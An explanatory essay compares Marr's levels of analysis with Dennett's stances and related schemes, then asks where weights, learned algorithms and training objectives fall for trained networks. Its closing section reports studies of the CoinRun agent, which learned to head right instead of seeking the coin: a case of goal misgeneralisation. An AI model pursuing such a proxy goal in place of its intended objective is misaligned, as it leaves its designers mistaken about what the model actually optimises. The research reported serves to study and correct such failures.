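# Marr's levels of analysis and Dennett's stances as ways to explain trained neural networks

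## What are Marr's three levels and Dennett's three stances?

Marr's levels of analysis and Dennett's stances are two schemes for describing the same system in several ways. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held that fully understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels: the problem it solves and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, distinguished three stances a person can take to predict a system: treating it as a physical object, as a thing with a design, or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

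Marr and Dennett developed their schemes in the 1970s and early 1980s, with brains, animals and hand-written programs in mind. Researchers now apply them to neural networks, whose numerical parameters are adjusted automatically during training. A person can read every parameter and still be unable to say how the network does what it does, so what counts as an explanation matters in practice.

### Marr's cash register

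Marr developed his levels of analysis because he was disappointed with physiology. During the 1950s and 1960s, physiologists recorded from single nerve cells and found some with recognisable functions, such as cells in the frog's retina that respond best to a small dark disc moving like a fly. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalls his own theory of the cerebellum, on which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells can learn over 200 patterns. He came to think that even if the theory was right, it did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. Similarly, finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother would not explain why the brain needs such a cell or how to build one. He used a simple machine, the cash register at a supermarket checkout, to show what was missing.

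Marr's computational level describes what a system computes and why that computation suits its task and environment. A cash register computes addition, a mapping that takes the pair (3, 4) to 7, and the theory of addition holds whether the numbers are written in Arabic, Roman or binary form. Addition suits the register's task because it follows the rules we expect prices to follow when we shop. Buying nothing should cost nothing (zero). The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill (commutativity), and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each separately (associativity). Buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing overall (inverses). Marr concludes that these rules define addition, which is why a register adds prices rather than multiplying them.

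As pure algebra, the four rules allow operations other than addition. A cash register that cubed two prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would obey all four rules, but it would charge about 2.08 for goods priced at 1 and 2. The rule about piles excludes this register only because separate payments add up, so a shopper who pays 1 and then 2 has paid 3 in total. Marr's conclusion still holds, but it depends on the environment even more than his list suggests.

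An explanation at the algorithmic level describes the representations a system uses and the steps by which it does the computation. A representation is a formal scheme for writing something down. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary. Each scheme makes some facts easy to see and others hard to see, so powers of ten are easy to recognize in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary. With Arabic numerals, the register can use the procedure taught in school. To add 37 and 25, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get the 6 in 62. Even for a given representation, there are usually several possible algorithms, and one may be faster while another is less sensitive to small errors in the data.

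The implementational level describes how a physical system realises the representations and steps. Cogs can hold and carry the digits in a mechanical cash register, and transistors do so in an electronic one. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm without cogs or transistors. Marr mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses using the standard algorithm, which never loses.

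These levels constrain one another only loosely, and Marr thought that people often explained phenomena at the wrong level. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb is mostly explained by physical mechanism. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. An explanation of it must mention the two solid shapes compatible with the drawing, whatever arrangement of nerve cells produces the flipping. Marr's work with Tomaso Poggio on how the brain matches the images from the two eyes illustrates this loose connection between levels. Experiments on human perception counted against their first algorithm and in favour of their second, but the computational theory did not change.

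Marr gave priority to the computational level, although he granted that algorithms and mechanisms are easier to observe. He argued that the computations perception requires depend more on the problem than on the hardware, so one can understand the algorithm more readily by studying the problem than by examining the hardware. He compared studying neurons alone to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. One needs to understand aerodynamics first, and then the shapes of feathers and wings make sense. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, quotes a 1975 article in which Marr considered early neural-network theories worthless unless they were closely tied to real anatomy and made surprising, testable predictions, because they left open which functions one wanted and why.

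Philosophers still disagree about how to read the computational level, which many take as only a statement of the function computed or a description of ideal performance. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, object that these readings omit Marr's question of why the system computes that function, which one can answer only by looking outside the system. Their example is a group of brainstem cells that turns signals for eye velocity into signals for eye position. The cells compute an integral because the distance the eye travels is the integral of its velocity. Bechtel and Shagrir also think Marr was too optimistic about how easily an investigator can find the relevant facts in the environment. They warn against confusing Marr's levels of analysis, which are three ways of studying one mechanism, with levels of organisation, such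 as those of a cell and the organ that contains it.

Marr's three levels were originally four. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) had one level for mechanisms, such as adders, multipliers and memories, and another for the hardware underneath. *Vision* merged these two. Much later, Poggio proposed putting learning and evolution above computation, arguing that a person who knows how a machine learns to recognise objects can build one without knowing which algorithm it ends up using.

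### Dennett's chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways for a person playing chess against a computer to predict its next move.

The physical stance means predicting a system from its physical state and the laws of nature. The player would trace the input energy through the computer's circuits to its reply. This method assumes nothing about what the machine is for, and in principle it would work even when the machine breaks down. In practice there are too many variables to calculate, so people keep the physical stance for cases where one obvious physical fact is enough to make the prediction, such as when the computer is unplugged or flooded.

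The design stance means assuming that a system works as designed. Someone who has a chess computer's program can work out its next move by following the instructions, without knowing what the circuits are made of. This can save a lot of work. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether brass wheels or silicon chips drive it. A design description can be coarse, treating a chess program as a set of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or it can go down to multipliers or individual transistors. The stance also works on things that no engineer designed, such as hearts, kidneys and a shrub that grows thicker after pruning. It fails when the system malfunctions. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, one can no longer predict its behavior from its design and has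 to go back to physics.

According to Dennett, the best chess programs had by 1971 become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. A player's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the goals and rules of chess and the computer's information about the board, and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, and it lets the player ignore both the circuits and the program. In Dennett's later description, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs.

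Predicting from the intentional stance takes less effort than predicting from the design stance, but it also assumes that the design is good as well as intact. A chess program with a weakness in the endgame will make a poor move there, and someone who reasons only about good moves will not predict it. Dennett lists other ways the prediction can fail: the predictor may be mistaken about the computer's goals or information, the position may have no single best move, or the computer may be better than the predictor at finding good moves. Strong chess programs are now better at this than every human player.

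A predictor can keep using the intentional stance despite small lapses in rationality, by first assuming perfect rationality and then revising downwards. Suppose a creature applies *modus ponens* (from "if A then B" and "A", infer "B") on some subjects and ignores it on others. The predictor can drop the general rule and ascribe a separate one for each subject on which the creature reasons properly. Each added rule makes prediction more cumbersome, and Dennett argues that once there are enough of them, the predictor is no longer assuming rationality and is predicting from the design stance.

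In 1971 Dennett treated the question of whether the computer really has beliefs as idle, since calling them "belief-analogues" would give the same predictions. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. His later notion of real patterns, regularities that allow a shorter description of the data than a full list, helps to spell out this claim.

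### Multiple realisability

Both schemes depend on multiple realisability, the fact that one higher-level description can be true of many different lower-level systems. A cash register and a child can both add, and a brass clock and a silicon one can both ring at seven. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gives an example where the algorithm changes with the hardware. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with the Fast Fourier Transform, a serial algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical algorithm that works in parallel.

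Because of multiple realisability, findings about one system can carry over to another. Bechtel and Shagrir describe a pattern that biologists often find in gene regulation, in which two elements inhibit each other. Over a broad range of settings, the pair can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has dropped much lower. Anyone who knows the pattern can expect this behaviour without modelling every molecule.

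Knowing that a machine adds does not show whether it carries digits, looks sums up in a table or counts. Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He would predict the same of Martians if he could converse with them, because he assumes only that they can get the answer right and want to. A correct prediction is therefore not evidence for any particular account of how they work out the answer.

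To choose between candidate algorithms, Marr recommends looking at errors, since different algorithms fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. The hardware also limits which algorithms are plausible. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas conventional computers of Marr's day had roughly as many connections as gates, so parallel algorithms that suit the brain may suit such a computer badly.

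### Weights, activations and next-token prediction

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. A unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 produces 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and it produces 0. These results, 2 and 0, are called activations, and the network computes new ones for each input using the same weights. Large networks have billions of weights or more.

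Training sets these weights automatically. It usually starts from random values and adjusts them to reduce or increase a quantity called the training objective, which is often a measure of error. After each batch of examples, the training procedure works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, then moves the weight a little in that direction. When training stops, the weights stay fixed. The result is the trained network, which is distinct from the learning process that produced it. The procedure this network carries out is its learned algorithm, which no programmer wrote.

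Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer changes these lists in two steps. In the first, called attention, each position in the text takes in information from itself and earlier positions, in proportions the network computes anew for each text. Engineers confusingly call these proportions "attention weights", though they are activations. The second step works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

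The network is first trained to predict the next token. At each position in a real text, its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, and zero only when *p* is 1. Training lowers the average error over a very large amount of text. Developers then usually train the network further, with other objectives, to turn it into an assistant. To write new text, a program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again.

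### Two different questions

Marr wanted to know what a complete explanation contains. By his standard, an engineer who can calculate every output of a cash register from its wiring diagram has still not explained the machine, because the diagram does not include the reason it adds. Each level covers a question that the others leave open, so an account that lacks one is incomplete, however accurate the rest is.

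Dennett asked how to predict a system with little effort, and for that purpose a person can use whichever stance works. The same person can consistently take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. But Dennett did not think that successful prediction was enough for psychology. A theorist who explains behaviour by beliefs and desires assumes the rationality that psychology ought to explain, which Dennett calls taking out a loan of intelligence. If a theory of the brain refers to signals and commands, something in the brain has to read the signals and obey the commands. The theorist repays the loan by finding mechanisms that do this without understanding anything. This method works down from a task to a design, as Marr's does, and the resemblance is close enough to raise the question of whether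 the two schemes are the same.

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can run a copy and get its output probabilities for any prompt, which nobody can do with a brain. This predicts the network's behavior one input at a time but doesn't explain it. Marr complained of the same problem in early artificial intelligence research, where often the only way to learn whether a program would handle a particular case was to run it.

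## Did contemporaries treat the two schemes as the same?

Contemporaries partly treated the two schemes as the same. In the 1980s and 1990s several researchers, including Dennett, thought that Marr's computational level and Dennett's intentional stance gave much the same kind of description. The full correspondence also matches the algorithmic level to the design stance and the implementational level to the physical stance. The researchers argued much less about those two pairs, and the full correspondence is stated most plainly in teaching notes.

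### Newell's knowledge level

Two years before Marr's *Vision* appeared, the computer scientist Allen Newell compared a scheme of his own with Dennett's in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He had noticed that his colleagues used "representation" almost technically, for data structures and the processes that read and write them, but used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has.

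To define knowledge, he added a level to the hierarchy that engineers already used to describe computers. The circuit level describes a computer in terms of voltages, the logic level in terms of bits, and the program or symbol level in terms of symbolic expressions. A programmer can work at the symbol level without knowing any electronics, but an engineer can build everything at that level from the level below.

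Newell put the knowledge level above these. At this level, the system is an agent with a body, some knowledge and some goals. Its one law, the principle of rationality, is that an agent who knows that an action will lead to one of its goals selects that action. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has promised to meet you there, you need no theory of her brain to expect her to turn up. If several actions would reach a goal, the agent selects all of them. An agent with two goals keeps only the actions that serve both, if there are any.

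An agent's knowledge and goals often don't determine what it does. Newell's example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival whom her lover would marry. She nods towards one door, and the story ends before the reader learns what is behind it. An observer who knew everything the princess knew and wanted still could not tell which door she chose. Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete because whole ranges of behaviour can be described only at the symbol level.

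Newell also denies that knowledge is a structure stored in the agent. A chess position is finite, but there is no obvious limit to the facts a player could draw from it, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or whether it still can if the bishop moves. An observer with no model of the player's thinking cannot list in advance which of these facts the player will find, so the observer credits the player with whatever the observer could work out. Taken literally, this means that anyone who knows some axioms knows everything that follows from them, which is false of people. Newell accepts this error because he treats the knowledge level as an approximation. It is good for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures, but poor for predicting whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

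Newell's knowledge level is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and Newell himself matched the two. He wrote that he and Dennett were trying to characterise "exactly the same class of systems", with rationality playing the same role in both accounts. He matched the symbol level to what he called Dennett's "subpersonal stance", which describes the parts and processes inside a mind. Dennett illustrated it with flow diagrams of AI programs. Newell did not match the symbol level to the design stance, at least not by name.

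Newell disagreed with Dennett mainly about whether the levels are real. He read Dennett's stances as system levels that exist only for the person who takes them. Newell replied that computer levels are not optional abstractions. You can describe any object by its mass and ignore the rest, but only some electronic circuits behave in a way that lets you describe them in terms of bits. So whether a system has a knowledge level is a fact about the system, and Newell allowed that his claim that there is such a level could be "dead wrong". The two positions are closer than they look, because by 1981 Dennett had tied being a believer to reliable prediction, and the observer doesn't decide whether the predictions come true.

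Newell defined every level, including the knowledge level, both autonomously (in its own terms) and by its construction from the level below. Dennett titled his 1986 commentary on a later chapter by Newell "Is There an Autonomous Knowledge Level?". The principle of rationality mentions nothing below the knowledge level, so the level is autonomous in Newell's sense, but it is incomplete because the principle leaves much behaviour unexplained. Newell and Dennett were still comparing their schemes in 1988, when Newell contributed *The intentional stance and the knowledge level* to a discussion of Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance* in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*.

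### Competence models and Pylyshyn's levels

The same 1988 discussion included David Kirsh's commentary "Competence Models Are Causal". The linguist Noam Chomsky had made "competence" a standard word for what a speaker knows, as opposed to how the speaker uses it on a given occasion, and Newell called knowledge a "competence-like" notion. The philosopher Andy Clark gives a more exact account in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, where a competence model describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. It can specify far more than the function being computed, but it leaves out the details of any one algorithm, so a whole class of algorithms can satisfy it.

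In the cash register example, the function specifies only that 37 and 25 give 62. A competence model might add that the register works column by column and passes something from one column to the next, without specifying whether it looks up each column's sum in a table or counts it out. Such a model falls between Marr's first two levels. If Kirsh's title is right and competence models are causal, then such a model is already a claim about what goes on inside the machine, and the border between the top two levels is less sharp than either scheme suggests.

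The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn also proposed three levels. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, quotes the main thesis of Pylyshyn's 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, that generalisations about behaviour occur at three autonomous levels, each with its own principles. Pylyshyn called them the biological or physical level, the symbolic or syntactic level, and the semantic or intentional level. An explanation at the semantic level refers to things that are not an intrinsic part of the system's state, such as numbers or somebody's need for assistance. McClamrock pairs the three levels with Marr's implementational, algorithmic and computational levels, respectively.

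Pylyshyn also called his top level "intentional", which makes it look closer to Dennett's intentional stance than it is. In philosophy, an intentional state is one that is about something. A system can have such states without having desires, as the states of a cash register can stand for prices. Dennett's stance requires such states too, but it also requires the predictor to assume that the system is rational and has desires.

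The philosopher McClamrock thought that Marr and Pylyshyn had both conflated two ways of changing a description. One is a change of grain, in which you break a component into smaller components. The other is a change of context, in which you stop describing a part by its role in the larger system and describe it by its own local properties. The same carburettor valve is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Redescribing a throttle as an air valve removes the context but keeps the grain the same. Redescribing addition as the carrying of digits changes both, since it switches from numbers to symbols and splits one operation into several steps.

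Because either change can happen without the other, McClamrock saw no reason for a system to have exactly three levels. How many algorithmic levels a system has is an empirical question. There could be none, or there could be many, as in a computer where one virtual machine runs inside another. At each algorithmic level, one can ask how the structure works, what its parts contribute to the whole, and what implements its basic operations. This is persuasive as a reading of Marr, but it complicates the match between the two schemes. A design description can be coarse or fine, so the design stance can apply at many levels of organisation.

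### Dennett on Marr

Dennett's clearest remarks on the subject are in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994). Students at the University of Southampton quoted the paper at length in commentaries they wrote in 2001. In the passages that Edvaldsson (2001) quotes, Dennett describes Marr's scheme as an order of work, from function to algorithm to physical implementation. He thought "computational" was a misleading name for the first step, understandably, since the word suggests a process and Marr's first level leaves the process out.

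Cattell (2001) quotes Dennett's list of what he shares with Marr and Newell. All three hold that a theorist can, in principle, specify the computed function independently of the other levels. Dennett calls this "the knowledge level or intentional level" in a parenthesis, which is the closest he comes to equating the three top levels. He adds that all three assume each cognitive system has a specifiable function, which the machinery is supposed to carry out optimally, and treat psychology as reverse engineering.

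Reverse engineering means working out the design considerations behind an existing object. In an example that Hunt (2001) quotes, Raytheon buys several of General Electric's widgets, runs them, x-rays them and takes them apart, asking why the wires are so heavy and what the extra memory registers are for. The engineers assume that every such question has an answer. The question about the wires concerns the hardware, so design here applies to all three of Marr's levels, not only the middle one.

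Dennett listed these shared assumptions to cast doubt on them. Critics including V. S. Ramachandran had objected that Marr idealised too much, by supposing that one could specify the function of vision in advance and that the brain performs it optimally. Dennett agreed that natural selection sets no goals in advance and guarantees no optimal solutions. Human engineers give each subsystem one job and insulate it from the rest, because they can't foresee the side effects of letting subsystems interact. Evolution has no foresight, so it has no reason to insulate anything, and it sometimes hits on useful side effects and produces parts with several functions. If brains are full of such parts, Dennett argued, a theorist who starts from the function and works down may never find the right design.

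Dennett therefore recommended also working from the bottom up, as artificial life researchers did when they specified many small elements and watched what large numbers of them did together. He counted connectionist models, the neural networks of the time, as a kind of artificial life. His criticism of the top-down method applies to his own intentional stance as much as to Marr's levels, since the stance also assumes that the system does what it ought to do. He included himself among those who had long taken the method for granted.

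### McCarthy's reading notes

The computer scientist John McCarthy read *The Intentional Stance* soon after it came out in 1987. *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (McCarthy, 1990) is a file of his notes, keyed to the pages of the book. In his note on page 74, McCarthy summarises Marr's levels as describing the function, the algorithm and the hardware. He objects that there are evidently levels more abstract than the first, such as one that gives the considerations on which the function is based.

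Marr would have answered that his first level already includes those considerations, because the computational theory of a cash register includes the reason why it adds. The objection therefore doesn't apply to Marr's own account, but it does apply to the shorthand that equates the computational level with "the function", which Dennett used in 1994. It also matters for how well the computational level matches the intentional stance. Someone who predicts a chess computer's move takes its goal of winning as given and doesn't have to explain why anyone would want a machine with that goal.

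McCarthy also thought that Dennett made too little use of the design stance, and that prediction was too modest an aim for science. A person could predict the paths of the planets to any degree of accuracy and still not know that energy is conserved.

McCarthy was more sympathetic to the idea that a high-level description holds only under certain conditions. He compared such a description to the data sheet for a D flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The manufacturer guarantees that the circuit will hold its bit only if the voltages and signal timing stay within stated limits. A computer designer can rely on the sheet and needs the physics mainly when something malfunctions. McCarthy suggested that beliefs and desires similarly predict behaviour only if the system starts in a proper state and receives proper inputs.

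### How the likeness became an identity

Three-level schemes were taught before *Vision* was published. McClamrock cites a 1979 cognitive psychology textbook by Glass, Holyoak and Santa that uses the labels content, form and medium. Once Marr's and Dennett's versions had both been published, it was natural to teach them together.

Teaching notes from the Homi Bhabha Centre for Science Education (HBCSE) in Mumbai introduce Dennett's levels first, citing a 1989 textbook by Stillings and colleagues for the chess computer, and then state that Marr "identified essentially the same levels". They later drop the qualifier and refer to "the three levels identified by Dennett/Marr". The notes also describe the levels as strictly independent, which neither Marr nor Dennett believed. Marr thought the levels were loosely connected, and in his 1994 summary of Marr, Dennett wrote that physical facts such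 as the machinery's maximum speed limit which algorithms are possible. Cattell's commentary similarly describes Newell's distinction between knowledge and symbol levels as the same as Marr's, although Newell's distinction has two levels and Marr's has three.

Marr and Dennett both ultimately wanted an explanation at the algorithmic level, though the shorthand tends to obscure this.

The table combines the comparisons above. Its last column follows Newell's hierarchy of computer levels.

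| Marr's level | Dennett's stance | Pylyshyn's level | Computer level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Intentional | Semantic | Knowledge level |
| Algorithmic | Design | Symbolic | Symbol level |
| Implementational | Physical | Biological | Register-transfer level and below |

The top row holds only if describing the task a system performs amounts to describing an agent with beliefs and desires. The middle row holds only if the algorithm that researchers find in a system is the same thing as its design. The bottom row requires deciding where the physical machinery begins, which is not obvious in a trained network because the weights are numbers that an engineer can copy from one chip to another.

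## Where do weights, learned algorithms and training objectives fall?

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to neural networks disagree about more than what belongs at the implementational level. A network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and units) can appear at two levels within a single paper.

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) uses the deep Q-network (DQN) as its main example. DQN learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and the training procedure adjusts it to collect more reward. Hamrick and Mohamed put the goal of maximising reward on the computational level. On the algorithmic level they put Q-learning, which estimates the future reward each action will bring and corrects the estimate after every step. Suppose the estimate for moving left is 5, the move earns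 1 point, and the best action in the next situation has an estimate of 6. If future reward counts for nine tenths of present reward, Q-learning moves the estimate from 5 towards 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Another algorithm, SARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so if that action has an estimate of 4, SARSA moves the estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. They put the rest of the software, including the architecture and the optimiser (the procedure that changes the weights), on the implementational level.

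Hamrick and Mohamed then analyse the part of the DQN that processes images. Here the architecture moves up from the implementation level to the algorithmic level. The algorithm is now the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and the implementation is the choice of processor. They expect readers to place some things differently, and they welcome this because it reveals hidden assumptions.

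Other researchers start from the trained network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, place the representations and procedures a network has learned on the algorithmic level. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. "It can complete sentences grammatically" is a computational-level claim. "It finds the subject, works out whether it is singular or plural, and picks the verb to match" is algorithmic, and "these neurons encode the number of the subject" is implementational. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, also put neurons on the implementational level, but they put the training objective on the computational level. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, puts only hardware on the lowest level.

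| Source | Computational | Algorithmic | Implementational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed on DQN | Choosing actions that maximise reward | Q-learning | Architecture, optimiser, other software choices |
| Hamrick and Mohamed on its vision network | Turning an image into a compact description that is unaffected by shifts in position | Convolutional architecture | Processors |
| Davies and Khakzar | The desired mapping from inputs to outputs | Learned representations and learned algorithm | Physical or software medium |
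| He and colleagues | The network's function and behaviour | The network's representations and steps | Neurons, attention heads, circuits |
| Ku and colleagues | Training objective and ideal solution | Representations and processes, inferred from behaviour | Weights, neurons, circuits |
| Angelou | Tasks, such as writing text that follows instructions | Training algorithms and the trained network | Processors and memory chips |

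### The learning process and the trained network

Much of this conflict comes from applying the levels to two different objects, the learning process and the trained network it produces. Davies and Khakzar point out that Hamrick and Mohamed's analysis of DQN is about the learning process. Q-learning sets the weights during training, and the trained network does not run it once learning has stopped.

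Davies and Khakzar add that Marr's levels give only trivial results for a trained network until somebody has interpreted the network. Before then, one can only say that the representations are the lists of activations and the algorithm is the forward pass, the layer-by-layer arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Apart from the values of the weights, this description would be the same for a network that translates French and one of the same architecture that writes code.

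Confusing the learning setup with the trained network can make an argument hard to settle. One complaint, in the spirit of the psychologist Gary Marcus's criticism of deep learning, is that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is in the game Breakout. Hamrick and Mohamed show that this could be a complaint about the goal, since DeepMind trained DQN to collect reward and not to discover objects, or about the convolutional network, which may be a poor way to represent separate objects. Both concern how DeepMind set up the learning. Whether a particular trained DQN has anything inside it that stands for the paddle is a separate question, and answering it requires examining the network.

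Treating the objects separately gives the following placements.

| Item | In the learning process | In the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Computational: the quantity that training reduces or increases | On no level, but part of the reason why the network computes what it does |
| Learning rule, such as Q-learning | Algorithmic | Absent |
| Architecture | Implementational | Implementational |
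| Weights | The product | Implementational |
| Learned algorithm | Nobody specifies it | Algorithmic |
| Chips | Implementational | Implementational, one step below the weights |

Most published placements fit one column or the other. Angelou's algorithmic level spans both because it includes training algorithms and the trained network. Ku and colleagues take the computational level from the learning process and the other two levels from the trained network. The entries for weights and the training objective need more argument.

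### Are the weights or the chips the implementation?

On a strict reading, Marr's implementational level covers only the physical hardware. An engineer can move the weights to a different chip or, given enough time, do the calculations with pencil and paper. The architecture and weights together make up a complete procedure, so on this reading they belong on the algorithmic level.

The case for calling weights implementational is that they carry out the learned algorithm as cogs carry out the carrying of digits. Many different sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm. For example, the unit from the first section has weights 2 and −1, so it produces 2 from inputs 3 and 4. Doubling its weights to 4 and −2 makes it produce 4, but if the next layer halves the weight it gives to this unit, nothing further along changes for any input. Reordering the units in a layer also makes no difference,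 as long as their connections move with them, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orders. An account of the learned algorithm should not depend on which of these equivalent sets of weights training happened to produce.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, make this relation more exact in a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. They treat a higher level as a coarser description that groups together all the lower-level states that don't differ in the relevant way. The algorithmic level groups together every implementation of the same algorithm, such as a program on a MacBook and a person sorting index cards by hand, if both use the same sorting algorithm. The method doesn't limit the number of levels to three, and they accept that one could define a hundred. They include a level if some theory needs it and the next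 coarser level can't express what the theory refers to.

By that test, weights and chips belong on separate levels. A researcher who wants to know how a language model finds the subject of a sentence has to look at weights and activations, but can ignore the make of chip. The chip matters for explaining why two machines with the same weights give slightly different activations. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits of the result. Marr and Poggio's original four levels already allowed for this separation, and Hamrick and Mohamed considered going back to them.

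With only three levels, where the weights go depends on the question. Someone studying the chip's workload can treat them as part of the algorithm, but someone looking for the learned algorithm, as interpretability researchers usually are, should treat them as its implementation. These researchers can change weights and activations and see what happens to the output, but they learn almost nothing from moving the network to another chip. The bottom level is then no longer physical in Marr's sense, even though He and colleagues speak of "physical components". Angelou calls Marr's levels a "leaky abstraction" for language models because any choice of where to draw the lines has to be argued for.

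Dennett's physical stance raises the same problem. A person who predicts a network's output by multiplying activations by weights uses arithmetic, not the laws of nature, and assumes that the computer works as designed. If a fault changes a number in memory, the machine's output will differ from the calculation, and only someone who knows about the fault could predict that output. So the person is taking the design stance towards the computer at a very fine grain, which Dennett allowed.

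With respect to the network, however, the same calculation has the advantages and drawbacks of the physical stance. It doesn't assume that the network is good at anything or has any purpose, so if somebody sets half the weights to zero, it still gives the damaged network's exact output. But it involves far too many numbers for a person to follow. A researcher who finds a simpler procedure in the weights and predicts from it is using a coarser description, which can fail if the network does something else on unusual inputs.

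### The CoinRun agent

The training objective can be a useful guide to a network at Marr's computational level, but it belongs to the learning process. Ku and colleagues recommend starting there because people write the objective down explicitly, so it is one of the few things about a modern AI system that they understand well. Next-token prediction, for example, helps to explain some of the errors that language models make. But when a language model answers a question, it has no actual next token to compare with its prediction, so it isn't computing its prediction error. Most assistants have also been trained on several objectives in turn, and it's unclear which of them would be the network's own.

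A further difficulty is that training on an objective can produce a network that does something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. They trained a network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, it still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

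Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment, but appears to pursue a reward R′ (getting to the right) instead of the reward R it was trained on (getting the coin). They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. On the training levels, R and R′ reward the same behaviour, so success in training cannot show which of them the network learned. This is a bit like the cash register that works with cubes and cube roots, which obeys Marr's four rules without adding.

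The agent largely ignored the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin placed at random. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the difference of 3.63 percentage points comes from the agent avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

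Their remedy also shows that the training levels do little to distinguish between possible rewards. Their algorithm used unrewarded play from 50 of the altered levels to produce two guesses about the reward, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right. After a person chose between the guesses and the agent trained further, it still got the coin in only 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary to the authors' company, so outsiders can't easily check why it works.

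Langosco and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the agent was going right against the alternative that it was heading for the end wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the wall was not its target. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Both are built on a shared network that processes the image. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and whether there was a coin made no discernible difference. In the test with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. One training objective had therefore produced two proxies for the coin in the same system, going right in the actor and being near the end wall in the critic.

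In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid the problem by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking for help consistently improved its performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state triggered a request only after it had made a mistake. Further investigation suggests that this state does not represent the coin at all. The evidence for Langosco and colleagues' agent is a little weaker. The coin sometimes appeared among the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate, so it may have had some influence.

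Ku and colleagues recommend treating a language model's departure from Bayesian ideals as a sign that one needs an explanation on another level. A similar approach, which would treat the agent's behaviour as a departure from the ideal solution and explain it by the missing representation, works less well. On the training levels the agent had nothing to correct, because it reliably reached the coin without having to recognise it.

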